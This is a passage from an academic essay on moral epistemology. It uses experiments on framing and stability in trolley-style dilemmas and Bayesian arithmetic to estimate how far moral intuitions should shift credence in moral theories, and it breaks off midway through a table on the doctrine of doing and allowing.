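The flip rate, the share of people whose verdict would differ under the other frame, therefore lies between 22% and 46%. In general, if a share *p* says yes under one frame and a share *q* under the other, the flip rate is at least the difference between *p* and *q* and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. The upper limit holds because each person who flips says yes once and no once. In the Mazda case, the two frames together yield 154 yeses and 46 noes per 100 people, so no more than 46 people can flip.

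If the two frames are equally common, the error rate due to framing is half the flip rate, because someone who flips gives a true verdict under one frame and a false one under the other. Framing alone therefore guarantees that between 11% and 23% of the verdicts in the Mazda experiment are false.

Sinnott-Armstrong's threshold was a 45% chance of error. Demaree-Cotton compares her 20% with it, but 20% is the share of people whose verdict depends on the frame. By her own method, framing guarantees an error rate of about 10%. It would have to change 90% of people's verdicts to guarantee an error rate of 45%. As Andow points out, evidence of framing alone could never show that yes-or-no verdicts are right less than half the time.

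That makes her case look stronger than she claimed, but only if framing is the sole source of error. Andow warns against confusing consistency with reliability, since people can be consistently wrong. A participant who rates the two lies equally in both orders has a flip rate of zero, but if the lie to a friend really is worse, that participant is wrong every time. Varying the frame cannot reveal this kind of error, so any error rate derived from flips is a lower bound.

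Disagreement between people reveals some of the hidden errors. If the lie to a friend is worse, 12% of the participants in one order and 34% in the other were mistaken, an average of 23%. If it isn't worse, an average of 77% were mistaken. So if the question has one right answer, at least 23% of the verdicts were false, however many people the order would have flipped. Framing explains 11 of those 23 points in the population with the fewest flips, and all of them in the population with the most. This method can't detect errors that everyone shares, so a unanimous verdict that stays the same in both orders could still be false.

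The halving step assumes that the frames are equally common, as they are in an experiment. Suppose instead that nine in ten readers meet the stranger's story first, and take the population with the fewest flips. If the common order favours the true answer, framing produces errors in only about 2% of verdicts. If it favours the false one, framing produces errors in about 20%. A discipline that always teaches its cases in the same order may therefore make fewer or more framing errors than the experiments suggest, and its members can't easily tell which.

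A reader who knows which frame she saw can better estimate the chance that her verdict followed it. Assuming the fewest possible flips, someone who read the stranger's story first and judged the lie to a friend to be worse has a 25% chance of having followed the frame (22 out of 88). Someone who read the friend's story first and saw no difference has a 65% chance (22 out of 34). Someone whose answer went against her frame has no chance of having followed it. Demaree-Cotton uses the average for everybody, because outside the laboratory people seldom know that a frame is at work, let alone which one. That is reasonable for most people, but a philosopher who has just read Push and now finds Switch wrong knows which frame is at work.

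Applying both limits to all 30 of Demaree-Cotton's results gives an average flip rate between 20% and 69%, and so an average error rate from framing between 10% and 34%. The top of that range is hardly credible. In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, for example, 32% of one group and 68% of the other rejected flipping the switch. To reach the upper limit, every participant would have to change their verdict with the order, a third of them in the opposite direction to the rest, and no explanation of order effects predicts that. The true figures are probably much closer to the bottom of the range, but we can't tell how close from experiments that show each person only one frame.

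### The dispute over the size of the effects

Joshua May is less worried about framing than Sinnott-Armstrong. In his book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), he argues that the evidence on framing does not undermine moral beliefs, because framing leaves most judgments unchanged and shifts the rest only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, reject May's estimates in their commentary *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019). They add that framing would be a problem for moral judgments even if the estimates were correct.

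Two years later, McDonald and colleagues objected in their meta-analysis that Demaree-Cotton had missed many published studies, and that a difference between two groups is not the probability that a frame determined a randomly chosen person's verdict. They also objected that a single average hides differences between people and between types of intuition. They concluded that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests.

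They are right that the subtraction gives only the lowest possible flip rate. But their own figures do not show that intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton thought. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, their pooled effect implies a flip rate of at least 22%, or at least about 10% after their correction for publication bias. Her corresponding figure is 20%. By this measure, the larger and more careful analysis finds effects about the same size as hers, or smaller.

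The two analyses also cover different things. Of her 30 results, 26 are order effects and the other four come from changing who the agent is. None compares "saved" with "die", although McDonald and colleagues describe her analysis as mainly about positive and negative wording. She excluded the disease problem because it asks people for a preference. McDonald and colleagues have a similar rule, yet nearly half of their results on scenarios use that problem in its original form. Her estimate is best read as one for order effects, and theirs as one for wording.

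Demaree-Cotton averaged only the significant results, leaving out 12 comparisons in which the researchers had found no effect. Significant results from small samples also tend to exaggerate effects. Including the omitted comparisons would lower her minimum flip rate, but people who move against the trend would raise the true rate above that minimum. Nobody has estimated the combined effect of these two distortions.

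The other half of the reply to May does not depend on these numbers. McDonald and colleagues argue that how much unreliability people should accept depends on how harmful mistakes are, and that moral mistakes can break up families and friendships. Demaree-Cotton concedes in a note that moral beliefs may have to meet a higher standard for this reason. She also wonders whether the errors might be less worrying if framing only made people stricter, since they would then never approve of something impermissible. But in Switch, a bystander who is too strict lets five people die instead of one.

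### Asking the same people twice

A within-subjects design can measure a flip rate directly by counting the people who change their answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of moral framing effect with this design and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. This is narrower than Sinnott-Armstrong's 2008 conclusion because it covers only some moral judgments.

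Besides the risk that people remember their first answer, there is a second problem with counting changes in this way. The count includes people who would have answered differently the second time even if the frame had stayed the same. A comparison between groups cancels out these changes because they are equally common in both. The count therefore needs a baseline, the rate at which people change their answers when the question is repeated unchanged.

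Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, provide one. They gave 288 people, nearly all of them in the UK, six dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others, and repeated the dilemmas six to eight days later. Participants rated whether the agent should act, from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 for "neither". Each participant saw the cases in the same order both times, so order effects can't explain the changes in their ratings. The experimenters changed only the characters' names in the text, to make the stories harder to recognise. A week later, 241 of the participants completed a third session.

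In Shark, someone can make a noise that diverts a shark from five swimmers to one. In Gas, someone can flip a switch to send poisonous gas into a room with one worker instead of a room with five. Push and Transplant are close to the versions described earlier. In Expedition, a hostage can win a guard's help by cutting a fellow hostage's throat. In Baby, a mother can smother her crying baby so that soldiers will not find the group she is hiding with. In the table, a reversal is a change in rating from one side of the midpoint to the other. The correlation is between ratings in the first two sessions and would be 1 if they matched perfectly.

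| Dilemma | Correlation | Any change, sessions 1 to 2 | Reversal, sessions 1 to 2 | Reversal, sessions 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% | 17% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% | 16% |
| Push | 0.72 | 48% | 10% | 7% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% | 6% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% | 15% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% | 10% |
| Average | 0.66 | 49% | 14% | 12% |

On average, about one verdict in seven reversed within a week. Since the two verdicts in a reversed pair can't both be true, at least 7% of all the verdicts in the first two sessions were false, even though the frame had not changed. The average reversal covered 3.6 points on a scale six points long, so the reversals were not just small adjustments around the midpoint.

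The steadiest verdicts were those on Transplant and Push. Shark and Gas, which resemble Switch in that someone diverts a threat from a larger group to a smaller one, were among the least steady. The order experiments show the same division, with Switch moving and Push staying put. This suggests that the two kinds of instability have a common source, perhaps that people have no settled view about diverting a threat. (Transplant's modest correlation is probably a side effect of agreement. If nearly everyone gives a similar rating, a few large changes are enough to lower it.)

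Helzer and colleagues (2017) also reported a correlation of 0.66, for five dilemmas answered twice at least eight days apart, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong count their own study as a replication. But Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average answer across the dilemmas, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation for each dilemma and then averaged the correlations. Averaging a person's answers first should cancel some of the random variation and raise the correlation, so verdicts on single cases may have been less stable in the earlier study.

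Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that verdicts on dilemmas and answers to two questionnaires about general moral statements were all about equally stable. He had expected the dilemma verdicts to be less stable, as one might, since dilemmas are meant to be hard. His result weakens Demaree-Cotton's suggestion that ordinary moral judgments are much steadier than the ones in her table. But she was talking about resistance to framing, and a judgment could be stable from week to week and still depend on how the question is worded.

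### Changes of mind for good reasons

Some participants may have changed their verdicts because they thought about the cases during the week, or discussed them with a friend, and came to a better view. These reversals would be less suspect than others because, although the earlier verdict would still have been false, the change would be a sign that the person can correct herself. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used the third session to find out how often this had happened.

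About 47% of participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study, and 16% said they had changed their mind as a result. These people accounted for only 17% of the changes between the first two sessions and 19% of the reversals. People don't always know why they changed an answer, so the figures are rough, but reported reflection leaves about four-fifths of the reversals unexplained.

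If the changes came from reasoning, reflective people should have changed their judgments more often. Participants took tests of open-mindedness, enjoyment of hard thinking, and the tendency to check a tempting first answer. None of these traits predicted changes in general. The last two predicted reversals, but weakly and in opposite directions, and participants' answers to the questions about enjoyment of thinking were not very consistent with one another.

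Someone who changes her mind for a reason should usually keep the new view, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report that the changes did not generally last. Their data show that a rating that had changed once was more likely to change again, with odds about three times as high for any change and five times as high for a reversal. A second reversal returns a verdict to its original side, but second reversals were less common than their description implies. If 12% of verdicts reversed between the later sessions, and the odds were five times as high for verdicts that had reversed before, then roughly a third of the earlier reversals were undone. The other two-thirds may have lasted at least another week, so this evidence is consistent with a fair number of real changes of mind.

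Some of the instability may also come from the survey itself, since people hurry, misread and click on the wrong number. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded participants who failed an attention check, but they accept that real-life judgments could be steadier. Newer studies repeat questions more often, which helps to separate momentary wavering from change over several days. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in five sessions, and made six of these choices twice in every session. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a similar design.

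### Changes in strength

Verdicts can also become stronger or weaker without changing sides, and a count of flips leaves these changes out. In the three-session study, an average of 49% of ratings differed between the first and second sessions: 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, 11% moved onto or off it, and 24% stayed on the same side but changed in strength. About half of the instability was therefore in strength alone.

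Andow argues that it matters a great deal. He imagines John and Jane, who both think it wrong to claim benefits without a legal entitlement and that the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first point and weakly about the second, while Jane feels the reverse. They agree on both verdicts but are likely to end up with very different views of a just benefits system. Similarly, almost everyone who judges trolley cases feels that the death of the one person counts against acting and that the five lives count in favour. Kantians and utilitarians differ in how they weigh these two considerations against each other.

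A frame that affects the strength of an intuition for only an hour can have lasting results. Andow describes a student whose class on climate change and future generations always comes straight after one on reproductive ethics. If this order weakens her intuitions about future people, she may dismiss an argument she would otherwise have taken up and choose a different topic for her graduate work.

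The experiments show that frames do change how strongly people hold their judgments. In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, judgments of four cases shifted by 0.74 to 0.95 standard deviations. Liao and colleagues asked people how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 6, that diverting the trolley in Loop is permissible. The average was 3.8 among people who had first seen Switch and 3.1 among those who had first seen Push. These averages mix people who changed sides with people who changed only how strongly they held their view, so they don't measure changes in strength alone.

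Jennifer Wright found that people's confidence predicts well which cases get stable yes-or-no answers, which might suggest that strong intuitions are safe from framing effects. Andow replies that confidence would predict stability even if framing shifted strong and weak intuitions equally far, because a weak intuition needs only a small shift to cross the midpoint. A strong intuition could lose as much force and still produce the same answer.

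His remedy is for philosophers to use the direction of their intuitions and ignore the strength. This would work only if direction is reliable, and it would make a faint inclination about Loop count as much as the conviction that torturing a child is wrong. He also doubts that philosophers could do it, because they probably weigh strength without noticing. It seems better to keep the information about strength and treat it as imprecise.

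### Several frames at once

Experiments usually vary one thing at a time, but the order of cases, their wording, and perhaps the question at the end can all influence a real reader at once. Demaree-Cotton considers the objection that these influences add up. If each of five frames had an independent 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten frames it would be 89%.

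Adding up the effects of separate frames overstates the danger, because frames can pull in opposite directions. Suppose ten frames each have two equally common versions, and switching versions moves a judgment by half a standard deviation. Each frame then pushes the judgment a quarter of a standard deviation up or down. If the pushes are independent, their typical combined size is 0.25 × √10, or about 0.8 standard deviations, which is roughly three times the size of a single push, not ten times. That would still be enough to reverse many verdicts close to the midpoint.

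There are probably fewer effective frames than people once thought. According to a post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, many philosophers believed at the height of priming research that all sorts of small things could change a judgment, including the decor of the room. The post argues that this general picture should be abandoned because the priming results failed to replicate, although framing effects are real. The three-session study supports the same conclusion. Participants' moods, tiredness and surroundings must have differed between sessions, and these differences, along with everything else that varied, reversed about 14% of verdicts. That is a substantial share, but far below the 67% or 89% from the simple calculation.

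Wording, order and the type of question would come on top of this. Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how moral frames combine, and McDonald and colleagues still listed it as an open question in 2021. The effects of wording and order partly cancelled out in the disease and meltdown choices in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment.

### Whether some people always flip

A flip rate of 20% could mean that everyone has a 20% chance of following the frame on each verdict, or that a fifth of people always follow it and the rest never do. Demaree-Cotton raises the problem that the existing experiments couldn't distinguish these possibilities. She notes that the second feels more worrying, because each person would have a 20% chance of being someone whose judgments always follow the frame.

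The difference matters when a theory rests on several verdicts. If a philosopher uses ten, the frame determines two of them on average on either account. But if each verdict carries an independent 20% risk, the chance that the frame determined five or more is about 3%. If a fifth of people always flip, that chance is 20%, and a philosopher in that group gains nothing by collecting more verdicts of the same kind.

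Research on framing outside ethics led Demaree-Cotton to expect that certain characteristics make people more susceptible to some framing effects and less susceptible to others, but that no group is fully immune or fully vulnerable.

The reversals in the three-session study allow a rough check on whether a few people account for most of the instability. If all participants had been equally likely to reverse on any given dilemma, about 41% would have reversed on none of the six between the first two sessions, 40% on one, 16% on two and 4% on three or more. The actual shares were 46%, 33%, 16% and 5%. Slightly more people than expected reversed on none or on three or more, but no small group was responsible for most of the changes. Most people seem to change their answers occasionally. The study did not vary the frames, so susceptibility to wording or order may still be concentrated in fewer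 people. An experimenter could find out by giving the same people many cases under many frames and counting how often each person's answers flip.

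## How much a framed intuition should move a credence

Bayes' rule turns an error rate into a change of credence, and the arithmetic is easiest with odds. A credence of 0.8, for example, is the same as odds of 4 to 1. For two rival theories, A and B,

odds on A after the evidence = odds on A before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true. A ratio of 3 triples the odds on A, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

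### One verdict on one case

Suppose theory A implies that pushing the hiker in Push is wrong, theory B implies that it is permissible, and a philosopher, Clara, is sure that one of the two theories is true. Pushing strikes her as wrong. Let e be her error rate on cases like this, and assume that she is as likely to condemn a permissible act as to approve of a wrong one. Then her verdict has probability 1 − e if A is true and e if B is true, so the likelihood ratio for A over B is (1 − e)/e.

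| Error rate e | Likelihood ratio | Credence in A, starting from 0.50 | Starting from 0.20 | Starting from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| 0.45 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The first row is optimistic, because on Demaree-Cotton's figures framing alone produces an error rate of about 0.10, and other mistakes add to that. Even at an error rate of 0.45, Sinnott-Armstrong's threshold, the verdict moves a credence of 0.5 by 0.05, and it stops moving the credence only when the error rate reaches 0.5.

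The ratio falls most steeply when the error rate is low. Raising the error rate from 0.01 to 0.10 cuts the ratio from 99 to 9, while raising it from 0.40 to 0.45 cuts the ratio only from 1.5 to 1.2. Evidence that moral verdicts are unstable should therefore matter most to people who thought theirs were almost always right.

An intuition's error rate can also change what someone ought to do. On the invented figures in the first section, the bystander should push only if their credence in utilitarianism is above about 0.71. Suppose they start at 0.80 and then have the intuition that pushing is wrong. If the intuition's error rate is 0.30, their credence falls to 0.63 and they should not push. If it is 0.45, their credence falls only to 0.77 and they should still push. They should push only if the error rate is above about 0.38.

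In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply the same rule to the leader of a foundation, who has a credence of only 0.01 that it matters morally whether hens live in cages. She can consult the philosophical literature, which she believes is right 90% of the time. If the literature supports the view that it matters, her credence should rise to 0.083. If she believed the literature was right only 75% of the time, her credence should rise to 0.029. She has $10 million to spend on either malaria nets or campaigns for cage-free eggs. On the book's assumptions about what the grants achieve, at 90% reliability she should be willing to pay up to $2.3 million to learn which view the literature supports, and at 75% about $300,000. At 70% she should pay nothing, because neither answer would change her decision.

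### When the frame is known

Clara's error rate is an average over many circumstances, and sometimes she knows which circumstances she is in. Suppose she judges Switch just after Push, which makes her more likely to call flipping the switch wrong. In this invented example, she would then condemn it with probability 0.9 if it is wrong and 0.5 if it is permissible. If she read Switch first, the probabilities would be 0.7 and 0.2.

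| Order | Clara's verdict | Likelihood ratio in favour of the verdict | Credence in the verdict, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push first | Wrong | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 | 0.64 |
| Switch first | Wrong | 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 | 0.78 |
| Push first | Permissible | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | 0.83 |
| Switch first | Permissible | 0.8/0.3 = 2.7 | 0.73 |

A verdict is stronger evidence when the frame pushes against it than when the frame favours it. If Clara has forgotten the order and thinks both orders equally likely, she should average the probabilities across the two orders before dividing, which gives 0.80/0.35, or about 2.3. Averaging the two ratios for "wrong" gives 2.65, which is too high.

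She could also judge Switch in both orders, on different days. Assume that order only moves people towards the verdict it favours. If she condemns flipping the switch both times, the ratio is still 3.5, as it was when she condemned it with Switch first. Her verdict after Push adds nothing, because anyone who condemns the act with Switch first would also condemn it after Push. If her verdict changes with the order, the pair of verdicts has probability 0.2 if the act is wrong and 0.3 if it is permissible. Her credence that it is wrong then falls from 0.50 to 0.40, so even a changed verdict can carry a little information.

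### Where a discounted credence ends up

Someone who stops trusting her intuitions should not, for that reason, divide her credence evenly between the theories. The last row of the first table shows that a worthless verdict leaves all three starting credences (0.50, 0.20 and 0.90) unchanged.

The same arithmetic corrects a credence that already reflects a verdict. Suppose that Clara has a credence of 0.60 in A after treating her verdict on Push as 90% reliable, and she now decides that 70% is more accurate. She divides her odds by the old ratio of 9 and multiplies them by the new one of 2.3, so her credence drops to 0.28. It falls below 0.5 because without the verdict it would have been only about 0.14.

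In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with curve fitting, a standard problem in the philosophy of science. A scientist has some measurements of two quantities and wants to predict the true value of one from the other. Some curve will pass through every point in any consistent set of measurements, but it usually predicts badly because it fits the errors as well as the facts, which is called overfitting. A straight line that narrowly misses most of the points may do better, although a scientist who always chose the simplest curve and ignored the measurements would also predict badly.

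On the Bayesian approach, the scientist considers hypotheses about how the quantities are related and about the error process, which makes the measurements differ from the true values. Together, these hypotheses determine how probable the measurements are. The scientist combines that probability with a prior, which is how plausible each hypothesis was before the new measurements.

Beckstead treats moral theories as curves and intuitions as the measurements they are fitted to. The axes might represent considerations such as total welfare, equality and fairness, with one more for the value of the outcome. He insists that intuitions are literally a kind of data and that the ordinary rules for data apply to them.

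One of these rules is that the more error the scientist expects, the more she should rely on her prior. If she knew her measurements were perfect, she could reject any curve that missed a single point. If her instrument showed "6" whatever she measured, she would have only her prior to go on. In ethics, the prior consists of background views about what morality is, general standards such as a preference for simple theories, and hunches about which theories are likely to be true. Beckstead does not try to settle which hunches or standards are rational, so two people who agree about every error rate can still reach very different credences.

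A hunch about a theory looks a lot like an intuition, though, and Beckstead accepts that judgments about general principles, like judgments about cases, are less reliable than most people believe. If Clara discounts her verdicts on trolley cases but not her feeling for principles, she favors the principles without justification. Which theories benefit from that is a separate question, but anyone who discounts should discount both kinds of judgment.

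### Noise and shared bias

One verdict with an error rate of 0.30 is weak evidence, so it is natural to collect more. Suppose Clara considers ten cases on which A and B disagree, and eight of her verdicts fit A. Two of the eight cancel the two that fit B, and the other six each multiply the odds on A by 7/3. The combined ratio is (7/3)⁶, or about 161, which raises her credence in A from 0.50 to 0.994.

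This is right only if the errors are independent, meaning that one false verdict does not make the next more likely to be false. Clara's errors probably aren't independent. In the experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, starting with Push lowered the ratings of all four other cases, so a single cause affected all four verdicts.

Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If ten measurements have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent ones. Clara therefore divides the logarithm of her ratio by 5.5, which lowers the ratio from 161 to about 2.5 and her credence to 0.72. The correction suits averages of measurements better than yes-or-no verdicts. A model designed for yes-or-no data, in which the error rate varies from one set of cases to another, gives a ratio of about 1.7 with the same average error rate and correlation.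 Under either method, ten verdicts provide about as much evidence as one. The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and a lower figure would discount the evidence less.

Beckstead explains the difference between noise and bias with two compasses. The first points north on average and is equally likely to be off by the same angle on either side, so its errors average out and anyone who watches it for long enough can work out where north is. The second is set to waver around a single reading of the first. It is better than no compass, but watching it for longer only makes it clearer where it is set, because all its readings share the error in that original reading.

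Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that something has reversed all of Clara's verdicts on a certain kind of case, and that each verdict also has an independent 0.1 chance of being flipped, whether or not this has happened. A single verdict is then false with probability 0.26. The table shows how a credence of 0.5 in A changes as she collects verdicts that all fit A. For comparison, it includes someone with the same error rate whose errors are independent.

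| Verdicts, all fitting A | Independent errors: ratio | Credence in A | Shared bias: ratio | Credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.74 | 2.8 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 0.89 | 3.8 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 23 | 0.96 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 10 | about 35,000 | over 0.999 | 4.0 | 0.80 |

With the shared bias, the ratio cannot exceed 0.8/0.2, or 4, however many verdicts there are. After the second or third case, Clara would learn more by finding out whether the bias exists than by thinking up another trolley problem.

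The instability described so far includes both noise and bias. When people reverse a verdict within a week and nothing about the case has changed, much of that is probably noise, which someone can average out by asking herself the question several times. An order effect can be either. If philosophers first meet Switch and Push in random orders, the resulting errors partly cancel across the profession. If their teachers all begin with Switch, the errors point the same way, and surveying more philosophers would not remove them.

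Beckstead's main evidence for shared bias is historical. People used to be confidently wrong about the treatment of women, slaves, foreigners, religious dissidents and many others, and nobody could have corrected these views by considering more cases of the same sort. Philosophers made such mistakes too, including Aristotle, who endorsed slavery. A framing experiment in his Athens might have found the same verdicts on slavery in every order and wording. Someone could reply that people then lacked facts that we have. Beckstead accepts that we should expect fewer errors now, but he thinks that people tend to find new justifications when the old ones fail, and that it would be surprising if ours were the first generation mostly free of such mistakes.

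### When the error rate is uncertain

Clara does not know her own error rate, so she has to spread her credence over several possible rates. Suppose she thinks 0.10 and 0.45 equally likely. For a single verdict she can use the average, 0.275, which gives a ratio of 2.6.

For ten verdicts, this shortcut gives far too large a ratio. With eight verdicts for A and two for B, an error rate of 0.275 gives a ratio of about 336. But the ten verdicts share one unknown error rate, so she should work out the probability of the whole set under each possible rate, average these probabilities for each theory, and then divide the average for A by the average for B. That gives a ratio of about 12, and a credence in A of 0.92 instead of 0.997.

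The gap arises because the shortcut understates how well B can explain the verdicts. If B is true, eight of Clara's ten verdicts are false, which is almost impossible at an error rate of 0.10 but happens about 2% of the time at 0.45. So if B is true, her error rate is almost certainly 0.45, and her verdicts are weak evidence. Uncertainty about the error rate therefore acts like a correlation between errors, because each false verdict raises the probability that the others are false too.

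### How much one counterexample counts

Philosophers often argue against a theory by describing a case in which its implication seems plainly wrong. Suppose that this verdict comes from a process that is right 60% of the time. If the verdict were the only evidence, the theory's probability could be at most 40%, because no theory is more probable than what it implies. Beckstead argues that this limit doesn't apply when there is other evidence. If Clara's other evidence gives her a credence of 0.95 in the theory, and its only rival implies the opposite about the case, the verdict multiplies the odds against the theory by 1.5. That lowers her credence to 0.93, so she should conclude that the verdict is probably wrong.

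Beckstead reports seeing philosophers reject the doctrine of double effect mainly because of Loop, and hedonism (the view that only pleasure makes a life go well) mainly because of Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that provides pleasant experiences. But Loop's ratings changed more with the order of the cases than those of any other case in O'Hara and colleagues' experiment.

A critic of the doctrine could reply that Loop is not an isolated counterexample, because anyone can invent a dozen variants that the doctrine also gets wrong. Beckstead thinks the variants add essentially nothing, since whatever distorts the verdict on Loop will distort the others. This is slightly too strong, because in the table above a second verdict of the same kind raised the credence from 0.74 to 0.79 by helping to rule out noise. But he is right that several different kinds of counterexample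 are much stronger evidence than many versions of one.

He also allows that a single counterexample can sometimes greatly lower credence in a theory. It must concern an implication that the theory's supporters never intended, in a type of case they had not considered, and the verdict must be one that people hold firmly about ordinary matters. His example comes from Derek Parfit. In Hell One, some people suffer terribly. In Hell Two, the same people suffer just as much, and there are many others who suffer slightly less. Average utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare, implies that Hell Two is better. If the verdict that it is not better has an error rate of 0.01, the ratio against the theory is 99, which lowers a credence of 0.95 to 0.16.

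Nobody has done such a calculation for all the cases that philosophers discuss, and Beckstead says that applying the Bayesian approach directly is not yet practical. He recommends considering a wide range of cases, noting which theories have implausible implications in each, and informally judging the overall fit alongside the prior. How much anyone's credence changes then depends on personal judgment.

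### Choosing an error rate without an answer key

All these calculations need a value for the error rate e, which we can't measure directly because we have no independent way to check which moral intuitions are true. People's contradictions give a lower bound on e, but the true rate could be much higher, so the bound alone isn't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio.

In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, 68% rejected flipping the switch when Push came first, and 32% when Switch did. These are the rates, in the two orders, at which people recognise a wrong act if flipping the switch is wrong, or condemn a permissible one if it is permissible. The likelihood ratio requires both kinds of rate, but an experiment on Switch can supply only one, and it doesn't show which. The other has to come from an assumption about how people judge similar cases.

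It is not obvious which cases are similar enough to share an error rate. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* predicts that order effects grow with the difficulty of the dilemma, and its author would not approve of murder for fun whatever story came first. A single error rate for all moral verdicts would therefore be too high for murder for fun and too low for Loop.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that people estimate how likely further study is to change their view on a moral question by counting the months they have spent on it and the number of times their view changed. Someone who has not studied the question can use the records of people who have. Each reversal means that the person held a false view before or after it, so these records are also evidence of how reliable people's judgment is. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord concede that some changes come from giving too much weight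 to the latest argument, but think that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also make people too slow to change. They don't say what anyone's credences should be. Their book, *Moral Uncertainty*, is mainly about how to act given one's credences, and its conclusion lists a reasonable distribution of credence across moral theories among the topics it did not cover.

Without an independent way to check which moral verdicts are correct, we can't measure their error rate precisely, but we can still estimate a rough range. If a reasonable range for difficult cases is 0.15 to 0.40, one verdict has a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 5.7, which raises a credence of 0.5 to between 0.60 and 0.85. A philosopher would therefore be wrong either to treat her verdict as decisive or to ignore it.

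A thorough sceptic could say that the error rate is just as likely to be 0.7 as 0.3, so that the average is 0.5 and every likelihood ratio is 1. Framing experiments can't refute this. But the sceptic would have to take the same view of judgments about principles, which would leave almost nothing to compare theories with. Eyesight has a similar problem, since we can't check it without relying on our senses.

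### What a theory implies about intuitions

Another objection is that moral philosophy is a priori, meaning that it doesn't depend on observation, so methods for handling measurements don't apply to it. Beckstead doubts the premise but argues, with an example from mathematics, that the method would work anyway. Suppose we want to know whether every differentiable function is continuous (it is), but we can't prove it and have only a fallible test for continuity. If the test gives the wrong answer 20% of the time and its errors are independent, we could run it 100 times on one function and be very sure of the answer if about 80 results agreed. But if it always gives the wrong answer for certain types of function and we don't know which, repeating it will soon stop helping. Sevilla, in *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics*, takes the point to be that Bayes' rule roughly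 describes how thinking alone can change someone's mind. Beckstead admits that there is no settled account of probabilities for mathematical claims. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it can't represent the uncertainty of someone who is still working out whether a claim is true.

A moral theory gives a probability to an intuition only together with a hypothesis about how people come to have intuitions. Utilitarianism is a claim about which acts are right, and by itself it implies nothing about how anyone will feel about pushing a hiker off a bridge. Asking how probable Clara's intuition is if utilitarianism is true makes sense only once we add such a hypothesis. Curve fitting works the same way, since the path of a falling ball implies nothing about what a camera will record until we add a hypothesis about how accurate the camera is.

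A drawback of this answer is that the hypothesis can favour one side. With the symmetric error rate, we assume that pushing is much less likely to seem wrong if it is permissible. A utilitarian may deny that. If people dislike killing with their bare hands because of how they evolved, and would dislike it just as much whichever theory were true, then the probability that pushing seems wrong might be 0.95 on both theories. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and the intuition should not change Clara's credence at all, however steady it is and however many people share it.

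The utilitarian has to show that the intuition would be almost as common if it were false, not just that it has a cause, since true beliefs have causes too. If the probability of having the intuition is 0.95 when it is true and 0.85 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and a credence of 0.5 in the intuition rises to 0.53. If the second probability is 0.50 instead, the ratio is 1.9 and the credence rises to 0.66.

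## Which moral theories lose support

When someone discounts a verdict, the theory that fitted it loses credence and the theories that clashed with it gain. Most of the famous objections to consequentialism are verdicts about particular cases, so evidence that such verdicts are unreliable could help consequentialism. How much it helps depends on which verdicts are affected, since some shift much more than others. Consequentialism also rests on intuitions, although Peter Singer, quoted in Butterfill's *Lecture 06*, a handout on moral psychology, describes the main debate in modern ethics as one between systematic theories, above all consequentialism, and theories grounded on intuitions.

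### Loss aversion and the doctrine of doing and allowing

In *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998), Tamara Horowitz used framing research to argue against the doctrine of doing and allowing, a deontological principle on which doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm to happen. Warren Quinn had defended the doctrine with a set of rescue cases, some taken from Philippa Foot.

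Horowitz explains the verdicts on these cases with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make choices. According to Kahneman and Tversky (1984), people normally think of small outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, not in terms of their total wealth. People also tend to be loss averse, giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. Suppose a rescuer can reach five dying people in time only by driving over someone trapped on the road. On Horowitz's account, the rescuer's reference point is that the trapped person is alive and the five are dead. Driving on therefore causes a loss, while stopping only misses a gain. If this is why driving on seems wrong, the verdict can be explained without a moral difference between doing and allowing.

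The table gives four cases as described in Dreisbach's 2012 dissertation, *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory*, which defends Quinn. The last column shows how the rescuer must regard the one person's death for loss aversion to produce Quinn's verdict.

| Case | What the rescuer considers doing | Quinn's verdict | The one death must seem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue I | Saving five people from drowning instead of one | Permissible | A missed gain |
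| Rescue II | Driving over a trapped person to reach five others | Wrong | A loss |
| Rescue III | Letting a rescue train run over a trapped man to reach five others | Wrong | A loss |
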